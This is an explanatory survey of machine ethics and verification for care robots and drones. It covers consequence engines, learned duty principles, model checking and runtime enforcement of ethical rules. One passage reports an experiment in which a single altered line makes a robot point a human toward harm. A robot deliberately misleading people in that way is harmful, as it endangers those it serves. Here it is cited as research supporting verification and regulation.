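Here d is the player's predicted final distance in metres from the wrong button. A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and a player half a metre away scores about 0.92. The human's score is q_h and the robot's is q_r. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed only the line of code that combined the scores.

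| Version | Value to maximise | If the "human" heads for the right button | If the "human" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | q_r | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing from the human's loss. It used the same predictions as the helpful robot but chose the action at the opposite end of the ranking.

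Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. They considered having each robot verify its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, so they want legislation.

The experiment shows convincingly how small the change can be. It is weaker evidence that ethical robots add to the danger, because other robots also need models of people. An automated car, for example, has to predict where pedestrians will go whether or not it has an ethical layer. The result matters for verification because a proof about the helpful version would not apply to a copy with one altered line. Inspectors would have to check the software on the robot that the customer receives.

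### Scoring actions on duties

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority when they conflict. The Andersons try to derive such a procedure from particular cases on which ethicists agree.

Their first robot application, EthEl, reminds a patient to take medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm missing it could do, the most good taking it could do, and how many hours each effect takes to develop. EthEl updates its scores for each action as the hours pass. It reminds the patient, or alerts the doctor or another overseer, once its principle ranks doing so above doing nothing. Commercial robots now have some of the same functions. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026)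 describes ElliQ, a home companion that tracks a user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson work through a case in which a patient refuses a medicine and would come to harm without it. They give an action a positive number for each duty it satisfies and a negative number for each duty it violates.

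| Action | Prevent harm | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 |

Notifying is two degrees better at preventing harm and two degrees worse at respecting autonomy. To decide whether that is a good exchange, the robot consults the principle. The one learned for medication reminders has a third duty, to benefit the patient. With Δ for the difference on each duty, notifying is preferable if:

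Δharm ≥ 1 ∨ Δbenefit ≥ 3 ∨ (Δharm ≥ −1 ∧ Δbenefit ≥ −3 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1)

A higher Δharm means that notifying prevents more harm. Here Δharm is 2, which meets the first condition, so the robot notifies. If the patient refuses a medicine that helps a little and can be missed without harm, the differences might be 0, 2 and −2. No condition holds, so the robot accepts the refusal. If the benefit is larger and its difference rises to 4, the second condition holds and the robot notifies.

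A later version chose among six actions. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows the actions' scores on seven duties when a reminder is due. Three of the duties score 0 for every action at that moment.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready (battery) | Do good | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
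| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The principle selects "remind". Adding up the scores would have left three actions tied, including going off to charge while the patient missed a dose. Unequal weights could break this tie, but *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) reports a proof that no set of fixed weights can capture every relationship between duties. A principle made of thresholds can let a duty decide the action in one situation but not in another.

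### Learning a principle from cases

GenEth is the Andersons' general tool for finding such principles. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. In one demonstration, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. An ethicist lists the relevant features of each case, scores both actions and names the better one. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. It also swaps the two actions to create a negative case, which the finished principle must reject.

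The first two cases turn on staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy:

| Case | Better action | Δlane | Δautonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 2 |
| The driver keeps drifting out of the lane on a clear road | Take control | 2 | −2 |

GenEth starts with a principle so general that every action is preferable to every other. That accepts the first case, but also its negative, in which Δautonomy is −2. The program raises the lower limits until the negative case drops out, leaving Δautonomy ≥ −1. The second case doesn't fit, because the better action there has a Δautonomy of −2. GenEth starts again with both cases and adds a second clause:

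(Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1) ∨ Δlane ≥ 1

This accepts both cases and rejects both negatives. The third case, a driver speeding to a hospital, required two more features: keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a missing feature, use a finer scale or correct a verdict. This is a strength of the method because it exposes distinctions that people make without stating them.

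The finished principle can also explain a decision. A robot that alerts a nurse can report which clause applied, and a reviewer can trace that clause back to the cases it was learned from.

### Where prediction goes wrong

A consequence engine depends on an accurate simulation. In the e-puck trials, Winfield and colleagues programmed the hole's location in advance and assumed that each "human" would keep moving in a straight line. Running a new simulation every half-second corrected small errors as A approached, but it could not have corrected a mistake about someone's intentions, such as failing to recognise that a worker was climbing into a manhole on purpose.

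The engine also treats its prediction as certain. Suppose the woman near the hole will keep walking with probability p, and otherwise will see the hole and stop. If the scores measure amounts of harm, standing still has an expected harm of 10p and bumping into her has a harm of 4. The collision is justified only if p is above 0.4, but the engine does not estimate p.

The robots standing in for people were easier to save than people would be. The Naos stopped automatically when another robot came within half a metre, whereas a person might step round or trip over the robot. The robot with the engine walked at up to 8 cm per second and the "human" at 3, both much slower than an adult's ordinary walking pace.

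A robot that looks only one move ahead can fail to reach a victim even when its simulation is accurate. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the two-victim scenario on a grid of 25 squares. At the start, the robot could detect no danger to either "human", so it went to the safe square nearest its goal. From there, the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second "human", and no single straight move could reach the victim. A planner that considered two moves could have waited in a better square.

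Fixed weights can give the wrong answer too. Suppose one action bruises a person (danger score 4) and leaves the robot unharmed, while another leaves the person unharmed and wrecks the robot (10). The human-first rule always sacrifices the robot, but a weighted sum does so only if the human's score counts for more than 2.5 times the robot's. Designers can set the weight that high, but they have to anticipate the case. The danger scores also don't account for context, since a collision scored 4 for a healthy adult might break a frail woman's hip.

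Some harms are hard to simulate. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulation suits physical safety but not threats to autonomy, and that it would probably miss many threats to privacy within a family. A simulation engine could predict that the woman on the kitchen floor would be safer if the robot called for help, but not how much overriding her refusal would harm her.

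### Where learned duties go wrong

The Andersons' method can represent that loss of autonomy, but someone has to supply the number. In the comparison above, notifying scores −1 for autonomy. That score may need to be different for a retired pharmacist who refuses a drug because of its side effects than for a patient who is too confused to understand the question. Like the consequence engine, the method also needs forecasts, because a doctor has to predict the harm of a missed dose.

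The principles were learned from few cases. An early version for medical decisions learned from four cases and gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14, but its simple scale allowed only 18 cases. The full driving principle comes from six cases. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that it leaves out much of what such a system would have to handle.

Even a principle that fits all its training cases can give strange results in other cases. Suppose that notifying a nurse would prevent one degree of harm but reduce benefit by three degrees, perhaps by waking a patient who badly needs sleep. The medication principle ranks notifying above not notifying because Δharm is 1. It also ranks not notifying above notifying, because Δbenefit is 3 when the actions are compared in the opposite order. The robot would treat the two as equally good and could do either. An ethicist might well disagree, but the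 principle will not change until someone enters a case like this one.

A different panel of ethicists could also give different verdicts and therefore produce a different principle. Anderson and Anderson answer that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This limit is sensible, but it may exclude the situations in which a care robot most needs guidance. When Anderson and Anderson put their cases to five ethicists, the most disputed group of cases concerned whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. A robot that finds someone on the floor who refuses help cannot avoid that decision, because doing nothing amounts to accepting the refusal.

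### Using both methods

The two methods have different enough weaknesses that combining them makes sense. Dennis and Fisher propose a central component that applies explicit ethical rules to evidence from several specialised ones. A simulator could estimate the risk of injury while other software checked what the person wanted and whether she understood the danger. Their example is a home robot that checks whether a smoker is aware of the risks and, if so, leaves him alone.

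Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built part of such a design and tested it on real robots. They kept the simulator but replaced the weighted sum with readable logical rules. They also added a planner that can propose new actions when the controller's options are not good enough, whereas both older methods could only choose the best action from the list they received. The rules were still Asimov's, which the team picked because they are simple and well known, not because they would suit a real care robot.

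## Proving that the decision layer follows its ethical priorities

Bremner and colleagues replaced the consequence engine's weighted sum with readable rules, partly so that they could prove properties of the engine. A model checker has to examine every state a program can reach. A score that can take any numerical value may produce an enormous or even infinite number of states, while rules that only compare one option with another produce far fewer.

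### Programs made of beliefs and plans

Most of this work uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs organised around three kinds of stored information. An agent's beliefs are statements about the world, such as "an aircraft is approaching head on", and they may be false. Its desires are its long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is pursuing now. The programmer also supplies plans, which have a trigger, a guard and a body. This is a simplified one for an unmanned aircraft:

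```
+intruder_ahead : B cruising <- +!avoid_collision
```

A new belief that an intruder is ahead triggers the plan. The guard requires the agent to believe that it is cruising, and the body gives the agent the goal of avoiding a collision. The agent repeats a short cycle in which it updates its beliefs from the sensors, picks a plan whose guard is true, and carries out the next step. Conventional control software flies the aircraft.

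A decision layer written this way suits a model checker because its choices are discrete and the reasons for them are stored in memory, where the checker can read them. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends such symbolic programs for high-level decisions in safety-critical robots, and recommends limiting neural networks, which are much harder to inspect, to tasks such as recognising objects.

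The four-state care robot in the first section was a hand-made model, and a proof about it would be worthless if the model left out something important. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) reduces this risk by running the agent's own program on a modified Java virtual machine. Wherever the program could receive different information, AJPF tries one possibility, continues until the program ends or returns to a state it has already examined, then goes back and tries another. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that this checking happens off-line, so it does not slow the robot down.

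### A rescue on 25 squares

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check a version of the consequence engine from the e-puck experiments. The original was in Python and AJPF needs Java, so they rewrote it in less than a week. Because they also needed a finite world, they moved the rescue to the 25-square grid, with the hole in its centre. The robot and two simulated humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

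The team used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They also tried to prove that neither human ever falls into the hole, but this was false because the hole can block the robot's way.

The team then looked for a weaker property that did hold. They made the simulated world report whether each human was in danger and whether the robot had a safe path to them. These reports had no effect on the robot's behaviour, but AJPF could refer to them. For the robot r and the human h1, the property is:

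□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

The square means "always", like the G in the first section, and B(r, p) means that the robot believes p. The formula means that it is always the case that if the robot believes human 1 is in danger and believes it has a safe path to human 1, then it will never believe that human 1 has fallen into the hole. The published formula closes the first bracket before the arrow, which would make the claim weaker, but the accompanying explanation applies "always" to the whole conditional. AJPF proved this property for both humans.

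Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never falls but human 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

These results are consistent because the proof covers only people the robot believes it can reach. The robot follows its ethical priorities, but its first move often leaves it unable to help human 2.

A robot could fail to satisfy the property even if it saved more people overall. Suppose it waited on a square from which it could reach both humans. If both headed for the hole at once, it might save only one, and so lose someone it believed it could reach. For this reason, Dennis and colleagues did not necessarily expect the property to hold for both humans. It held because whenever both moved together, the hole happened to be between the robot and human 2.

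The probabilities also differ from those in the laboratory. The grid robot always saves at least one human and saves both about 28% of the time, whereas the e-puck saved at least one 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. The team attributes this mainly to the grid being so crude that the robot can cross the whole arena in one step. A proof on the grid is therefore poor evidence of how many people a physical robot would save.

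### The engine without a world

A rescue on the grid can fail either because the engine ranks its options wrongly or because all the options are bad. To test the ranking alone, the team removed the grid and connected the engine to an artificial environment with four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored every one.

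The team proved that if the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. If the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every alternative would either do the same or make the human fall or collide with something. The team proved similar properties for the remaining outcomes.

This is better evidence about the engine than the grid proof because it does not depend on people's positions. Verifying a priority order shows only that the engine never chooses an option when it has one it ranks as better, so the engine can satisfy these properties even if a person comes to harm on every run. Verification does not show whether the engine's predictions are right or whether someone should have given it better options.

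### Choosing the least unethical plan

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies the same approach to whole plans. It describes Ethan, a BDI language for unmanned aircraft, and assumes that the aircraft's ordinary plans are already ethical and that engineers have verified them against the Rules of the Air. The agent reasons about ethics only when no ordinary plan applies or the one it has tried isn't working. It then requests new plans from a route planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. People rank these concerns in advance for each phase of flight.

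In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three others, and a higher number means a more serious violation:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

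The agent compares the plans from the most serious rank downwards. If nₖ(p) is the number of rank-k concerns that plan p violates, then p is more ethical than q when nₖ(p) < nₖ(q) at the highest rank k where the two counts differ. The field with people is the only site with a violation at rank 5, so landing there is the least ethical choice. The power-line field and the road have the same number of violations at rank 4. At rank 3 the power-line field has one violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road.

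Under this ordering, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one. That seems right when the serious violation is hitting a person, but the agent also ignores how likely each violation is. It ranks a road that a car might enter at any moment above a field with one farmer at its far end, if the planner has labelled the road empty.

For the proof, the team used a scenario with an intruder aircraft on a collision course. The rules require a right turn, which the agent tries, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (2), a return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4), and an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft (4) or objects on the ground (3) and breaks the low-flying rule (2). AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. One of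 the properties was:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

Here φ₃ is the concern about objects on the ground and φ₄ is the one about aircraft. The formula means that whenever the selected plan risks hitting something on the ground, every plan the agent has not yet tried risks hitting either something on the ground or an aircraft. AJPF checked four such properties, one for each concern, exploring 54 states and taking between 21 and 25 seconds for each.

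A fuller version of this work appeared in 2016. According to Dennis and Fisher's summary of its main result, the agent selects a plan that violates an ethical principle only if all the other available plans are worse. However, some of the others could be equally bad, since the ranking allows ties.

### A correct proof about the wrong priorities

The agent's priorities come from outside, and a proof that it follows them would hold even if they were terrible. The 2013 paper contains an accidental example. An unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights to the left, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The text ranks the possible outcomes from least to most serious: damaging the unmanned aircraft (1), hitting airport equipment (2), hitting people (3) and hitting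 the manned aircraft (4). The agent therefore turns left, into the lights.

The program listing in the same paper reverses these four ranks, presumably by mistake. An agent that ran the listing as printed would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, but a proof that it always picks the least unethical plan according to its ranking would still succeed.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask which properties are worth proving, given that people disagree about so many ethical dilemmas. They find two useful kinds in their own work. The first is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, for example that the aircraft always picks a least unethical plan. The second is that the program chooses the right action in a specific scenario where people already agree on what that action is. They compare checking the first kind to verification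 and checking the second to validation.

Their example of a scenario check comes from the 2016 study, in which the aircraft might also have an empty field to land in. AJPF tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on a public road only when there is no empty field. A check like this on the runway would have exposed the reversed ranks at once. But it can only cover scenarios that somebody thinks of, and it can't help where people disagree on the answer.

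### Changing the context or the theory

An aircraft's priorities may change between taxiing and landing, and a home robot's may change when a visitor arrives. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues attach a condition, called a guard, to each context-dependent part of the ethical code. When the guard becomes true, the agent updates its rules or its model of the situation before it reasons further. A model checker can then test whether the agent respects its stakeholders' most important values in every context.

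Contexts can also overlap. Suppose the rules for landing rank hitting a fence below hitting a vehicle, and the rules for bad weather rank hitting a fence below losing radio contact. An aircraft landing in a storm then has no ranking between hitting a vehicle and losing radio contact. The 2013 team avoided this problem by assuming that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith that uses a logic of obligations to handle changing surroundings and several agents at once. Their case study is an unmanned aircraft.

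The 2021 system, Juno, combines a BDI agent with HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), software that can apply different ethical theories to a description of actions, their causes and their effects. Designers can therefore change the theory without changing the description. This sometimes has surprising results, including one that Dennis and Fisher report from building a smart home.

A fire breaks out at night. The home can switch on the lights and order an evacuation, but people can leave only if they can see. The designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity, and a value of 10 to people's safety. Switching on the lights and evacuating therefore has a total value of 9, so it would be acceptable under a theory that simply added up the values.

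The designers had chosen the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. It permits an action with both good and bad effects only if nobody intends the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. The designers had described the lights being on as a bad effect. But people needed the lights on to see, leave and reach safety, which made this bad effect a means to the good one, so the home would not evacuate.

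Each line of the description looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. They use the example to argue that stakeholder approval cannot replace verification. Checking a simple scenario property, that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night, is enough to reveal the fault.

The team could not agree on a repair in 2021, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The cost is then a side effect of the lights instead of a means of escape, so the principle permits the evacuation. This works, but it is a little worrying that the verdict changed only because a programmer described the same fire, lights and electricity bill differently.

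### Verifying the rules of a physical robot

A weakness of the 2015 study was that the team verified a rewritten engine, not the Python code that had controlled the e-pucks. Bremner and colleagues solved much of this problem by writing a BDI library for Python and a translator that turns programs using it into a form AJPF can check. AJPF still checks a translation and treats the surrounding Python code as part of the environment, but nobody has to rewrite the ethical rules by hand.

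The rules were their version of Asimov's laws, and the team wrote one property for each law. If the robot has selected task 1, then:

- task 2 would not have been better for the human's safety;
- if task 2 would have brought the robot closer to the place a human ordered it to go, task 1 is better for the human's safety;
- if task 2 would have been safer for the robot, task 1 is better for the human's safety or for obeying the order.

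The checker supplied every possible result of comparing the tasks and applied the rules to each one to make the choice, without simulating rooms or people. Checking two tasks was quick, but adding a third made the job far larger.

| Tasks to choose from | Assumption about the comparisons | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
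| 3 | They are consistent with one another | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

Much of the growth comes from the number of pairs. On each of the three laws, the first task in a pair is better, the second is better, or neither is, so each pair has 3³ = 27 possible combinations. Three tasks form three pairs and so have 27³ = 19,683 combinations, before the checker considers the tie-breaking rules. Five tasks form ten pairs and have 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion.

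Many of these combinations are impossible in practice. In one, task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1, so the program finds no best task and selects nothing. AJPF soon found such a case when the team tried to prove that the robot always chooses some task. The team then assumed that the comparisons are never circular, which made the three-task proofs possible, and supported the assumption with informal arguments about distances in space.

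Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three when the human is in danger. In their experiments, however, the robot compared five tasks, since it already had two destinations. The result probably extends to five because the rules compare tasks two at a time and the order is consistent, but the model checker did not verify this.

### Checking a design against SLEEC rules

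AJPF needs a finished program, or at least a finished decision module. Engineers can find some faults earlier by checking the design in RoboChart, a notation for drawing a robot's behaviour as state machines with time limits. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) explains that RoboChart's software translates the diagrams into a process algebra and passes them to a model checker called FDR. The software automatically generates basic checks, such as whether the robot can get stuck. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) adds that more complex properties still require a good understanding of the algebra.

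The SLEEC tools translate their rules into the same algebra, so they can compare a RoboChart design with a ruleset directly. The usual definitions of conformance are not quite suitable, because they do not separate what a robot needs for its task from what it needs to determine whether a rule applies. A rule about temperatures above 35 °C, for example, should not require the robot to have a thermometer if it can get the reading from the house. The tools therefore use a definition that treats measures, such as temperature, differently from other events.

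*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* illustrates the check with a possible design for the ALMI home robot. The engineers have inadvertently given finishing the current task priority over emergencies. The fall rule requires a call within four minutes unless the user does not assent. The checker returns a run that breaks it:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
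|---|---|
| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when it detects the user on the floor |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

In the tool's output, the robot calls five tocks, or minutes, after the fall. The user agreed to the call, so no exception to the four-minute limit applies and the robot is a minute late. The robot calls two minutes after abandoning the ingredients. If that delay stays the same, a repaired design must have the robot abandon them within two minutes of the fall.

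The fault is in how the design combines cooking with emergencies, not in the rules, so checking the ruleset alone would not find it. Existing tools can turn a verified RoboChart design into code, but the times in the diagram are still the engineers' estimates. If the robot takes three minutes instead of two to get an answer from a confused user, it could break the rule even though its design passed verification.

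### What the robot believes and what is true

All the AJPF proofs concern the information that reaches the decision layer. The last part of the grid formula requires that the robot never *believes* human 1 has fallen into the hole. A robot with a broken camera could satisfy this, because it would never believe that anyone had fallen or was in danger. This made no difference on the grid, because the simulation always gave the robot correct information.

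Suppose a care robot's decision layer has been proved to call for help whenever the robot believes that a person is on the floor and unresponsive. If an unresponsive woman on the floor groans and the speech recogniser transcribes the groan as "no", the robot believes that she is awake and refusing help. It then correctly follows its rule for refusals and doesn't call. The proof is still valid even though the woman gets no help. If the robot recognises 95 out of 100 unresponsive people as unresponsive, the proof guarantees a call for only those 95.

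Bremner and colleagues accept this limit. They write that nobody can prove a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but "we can show its actions are taken for ...". Such a proof is useful because it rules out a class of possible faults. If a verified robot fails to call, investigators can exclude the decision rules the proof covered and check the microphone, the speech recogniser or the rule about refusals.

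Crude models can also be more useful for finding faults than their lack of realism suggests. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs that appeared in a robot's field tests, in which a simple simulation could reproduce all but one. This result supports using small models to look for errors. It is much weaker support for concluding that a robot is safe because its model contains no errors, since a bug the model misses could be the one that endangers someone.

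## Enforcing ethical rules while the robot is working

A proof about a care robot covers only the situations in its model, and the woman's home may change after the robot arrives. Her grandson may move in, her illness may get worse, or she may decide that she doesn't want the camera on in the evening. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists changed surroundings, new laws and shifts in what people find acceptable among the things that can invalidate earlier verification. Engineers therefore also check robots while the robots are working.

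Runtime verification monitors a system as it runs and reports when it breaks a rule. Runtime enforcement also changes what the system does, ideally before it breaks the rule. If a woman falls and the robot has four minutes to call for help, a monitor would report after four minutes that no call had gone out, while an enforcer would place the call.

Monitoring one run is much easier than checking all possible runs. Let t be the trace of events so far, L(M) the set of all traces a model can produce, and L(R), as before, the set of traces that obey the rules. A monitor checks whether t ∈ L(R), while a model checker has to establish that L(M) ⊆ L(R). The monitor also observes the real robot, including its worn motors and slow network. But it provides no information about future runs, and a robot that has obeyed the rules so far could still break one before it is switched off.

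Monitors can check whether a proof's assumptions still hold, as well as how the robot behaves. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes a monitor that recognises unusual interactions with the environment and so reveals when an earlier proof no longer applies. If the proof about the woman's robot assumed that she lived alone, hearing her grandson's voice would be a sign that the proof might no longer apply.

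### From a sensor reading to an obligation

De Sanctis and colleagues built their enforcement system, SLEEC@run.time, for the robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. It wraps around the robot's existing software and works in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention. A room at 26 °C or more, for example, becomes "too warm".
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs an executable model of the rules, which returns any obligations that now apply.
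3. An executor translates each obligation into tasks, such as showing an exercise on the screen.
4. The robot's own planner carries out these tasks ahead of the ones it had already planned.

The rule model is an abstract state machine, a formal notation in which each step updates the state if certain conditions hold. Engineers can analyse this model before deployment and then run it on the robot without rewriting the verified rules as a separate program.

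The team divides the robot's possible states into three regions.

| Region | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-respectful | No rule applies | The patient is exercising without complaint |
| Ethics-critical | A rule applies, and the robot can still do what it requires | The patient has stopped exercising |
| Ethics-disregarding | The robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back | The robot fails to alert a nurse when a rule requires it |

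The "critical" region is broader than its name suggests. For example, when a patient is ready to train, the robot is in this region until it has greeted him and started the session.

The respectful region is harder to identify than it appears from the table, because its definition depends on the ruleset being complete. If a patient undresses in front of the robot's camera after a session, none of the nine rules applies, and the software cannot distinguish this from a harmless situation. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that an incomplete ruleset can put the robot in the disregarding region.

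### A patient who stops exercising

One of the nine rules applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. This default has three defeaters, in the following order:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage him.
- If the robot has already encouraged him, ask on the screen how he wants to continue.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, tell him that the session is suspended and alert a nurse.

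The enforcer uses Troquard and colleagues' reading of "unless", under which a later defeater applies only if all the earlier ones are also true.

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask how he wants to continue |
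| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

If a patient stops after 8 of his 12 squats, the robot encourages him. If he stays in his chair, it asks whether he would like a longer rest or a drink of water. If he has hurt his knee, it alerts a nurse. The team chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and to distinguish a temporary lack of motivation from a physical problem.

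The first two rows of the table are worrying, though. A patient who has chest pain after finishing all 12 squats will see the next exercise a minute later, and one who stops at 8 because of chest pain will hear encouragement. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that severe physical problems need handling and assign them to the robot's ordinary mission software. But the planner puts the enforcer's tasks ahead of its own, so unless the designers make an exception for emergencies, the robot could encourage the patient instead of calling the nurse. Under the other reading of "unless", in which the last true exception takes precedence, the robot would alert the nurse in every one of these cases.

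### What the tests covered

Four academics reviewed the rules in separate interviews, and the team revised the rules as the interviews went on. The reviewers found gaps, one of which led to a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. All four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC rules, so they were well placed to judge whether the rules were clear and well formed, but their approval is weak evidence that patients or nurses would accept the rules.

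The team then generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions, and in every case the software returned the obligations that the rules prescribed. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they do not assess whether the rules are good. If a rule had prescribed encouraging a patient with chest pain, doing so would have counted as a success. The tests also do not cover perception, because the team simulated the sensing instead of using a camera to count squats and a microphone to pick up complaints.

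On average, the robot received its obligation 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. The rule model accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of the average. The average delay is trivial for a robot that offers encouragement, but it matters more for a moving robot, which would cover 7.6 centimetres in that time at 1 metre per second. A real robot would also need time to recognise that the patient had stopped.

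De Sanctis and colleagues measured how the delay grows in 5,500 tests on 110 artificial rulesets of 10 to 60 rules each. The rule model's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. A ruleset about the size of a published 39-rule set for an automated car took 15 milliseconds. At around 300 clauses the time approached 300 milliseconds, and on that trend the largest set, with 1,200 clauses, would need several seconds. Published rulesets are much smaller, so speed is not a pressing problem.

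In the trial on a real humanoid robot, ARI, the team ran only the exercise rule. ARI showed exercises and asked for the patient's wishes when the rule required it. The prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the minute's rest. It also could not have enforced the mealtime rule that gives the robot five minutes to wake a sleeping patient before it alerts a nurse.

### Monitors near people and in space

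Runtime verification has been used on robots for longer than ethical enforcement has. One widely applicable tool is ROSMonitoring, which works with the Robot Operating System (ROS), the software that connects the components of many robots. ROSMonitoring intercepts messages between components and passes them to a separate program that checks them against a formal property.

In *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues applied runtime verification to an industrial robotics contest set in a simulated warehouse. The monitor checked that a robot hanging from an overhead gantry kept its distance from a human operator, with limits based on standards for robots that work alongside people. This distance is a good property to monitor because it is simple and a breach can injure someone. But the operator was simulated, so the trial does not show how reliably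 sensors would measure the distance to a real worker.

The space-debris project from the first section shows how much can go undetected in simulation. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) monitored a robotic arm as it gripped a model rocket motor and pulled it closer.

| Requirement | In simulation | On the testbed | Revised requirement |
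|---|---|---|---|
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | Met | Not always reached | 100–180 newtons |
| Pull the target 0.3–0.5 metres | Met | Pulled too short a distance | 0.2–0.5 metres |

The required force was the gripper's maximum, and the arm's safety mode limited how far it could pull. Revising the requirement after a failed test is justified here if a weaker grip still holds the target, and the team used experiments to choose the new range. When the team deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons in another trial, the target slipped and the monitors detected the fault.

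These monitors read log files after each run and did not intervene. That is enough to find bad requirements on a testbed, but in orbit, a report that the arm had let go of a rocket stage would come too late.

### When the intervention is unsafe

Blocking a message does not always stop a robot. ROS robots carry out long tasks, such as driving to another room, as "actions" that send back progress reports. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, point out that if a monitor blocks a report, the robot keeps driving. Their extension of ROSMonitoring can refuse a task before it starts or send a request to cancel one already under way.

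They tested it on a simulated mobile robot carrying a box. Two metres into a five-metre drive, the robot received a request to open its gripper. Without the monitor it dropped the box, and with the monitor it refused the request and drove on. In a separate stress test, monitoring added roughly 5 to 17 milliseconds per task. This delay severely slowed very short tasks but would hardly affect a drive of this length.

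The same rule could do harm in a different situation. If the gripper had caught someone's sleeve, the robot should open it, but the monitor would block this while the robot was driving. A monitor needs exceptions as much as the software it supervises does.

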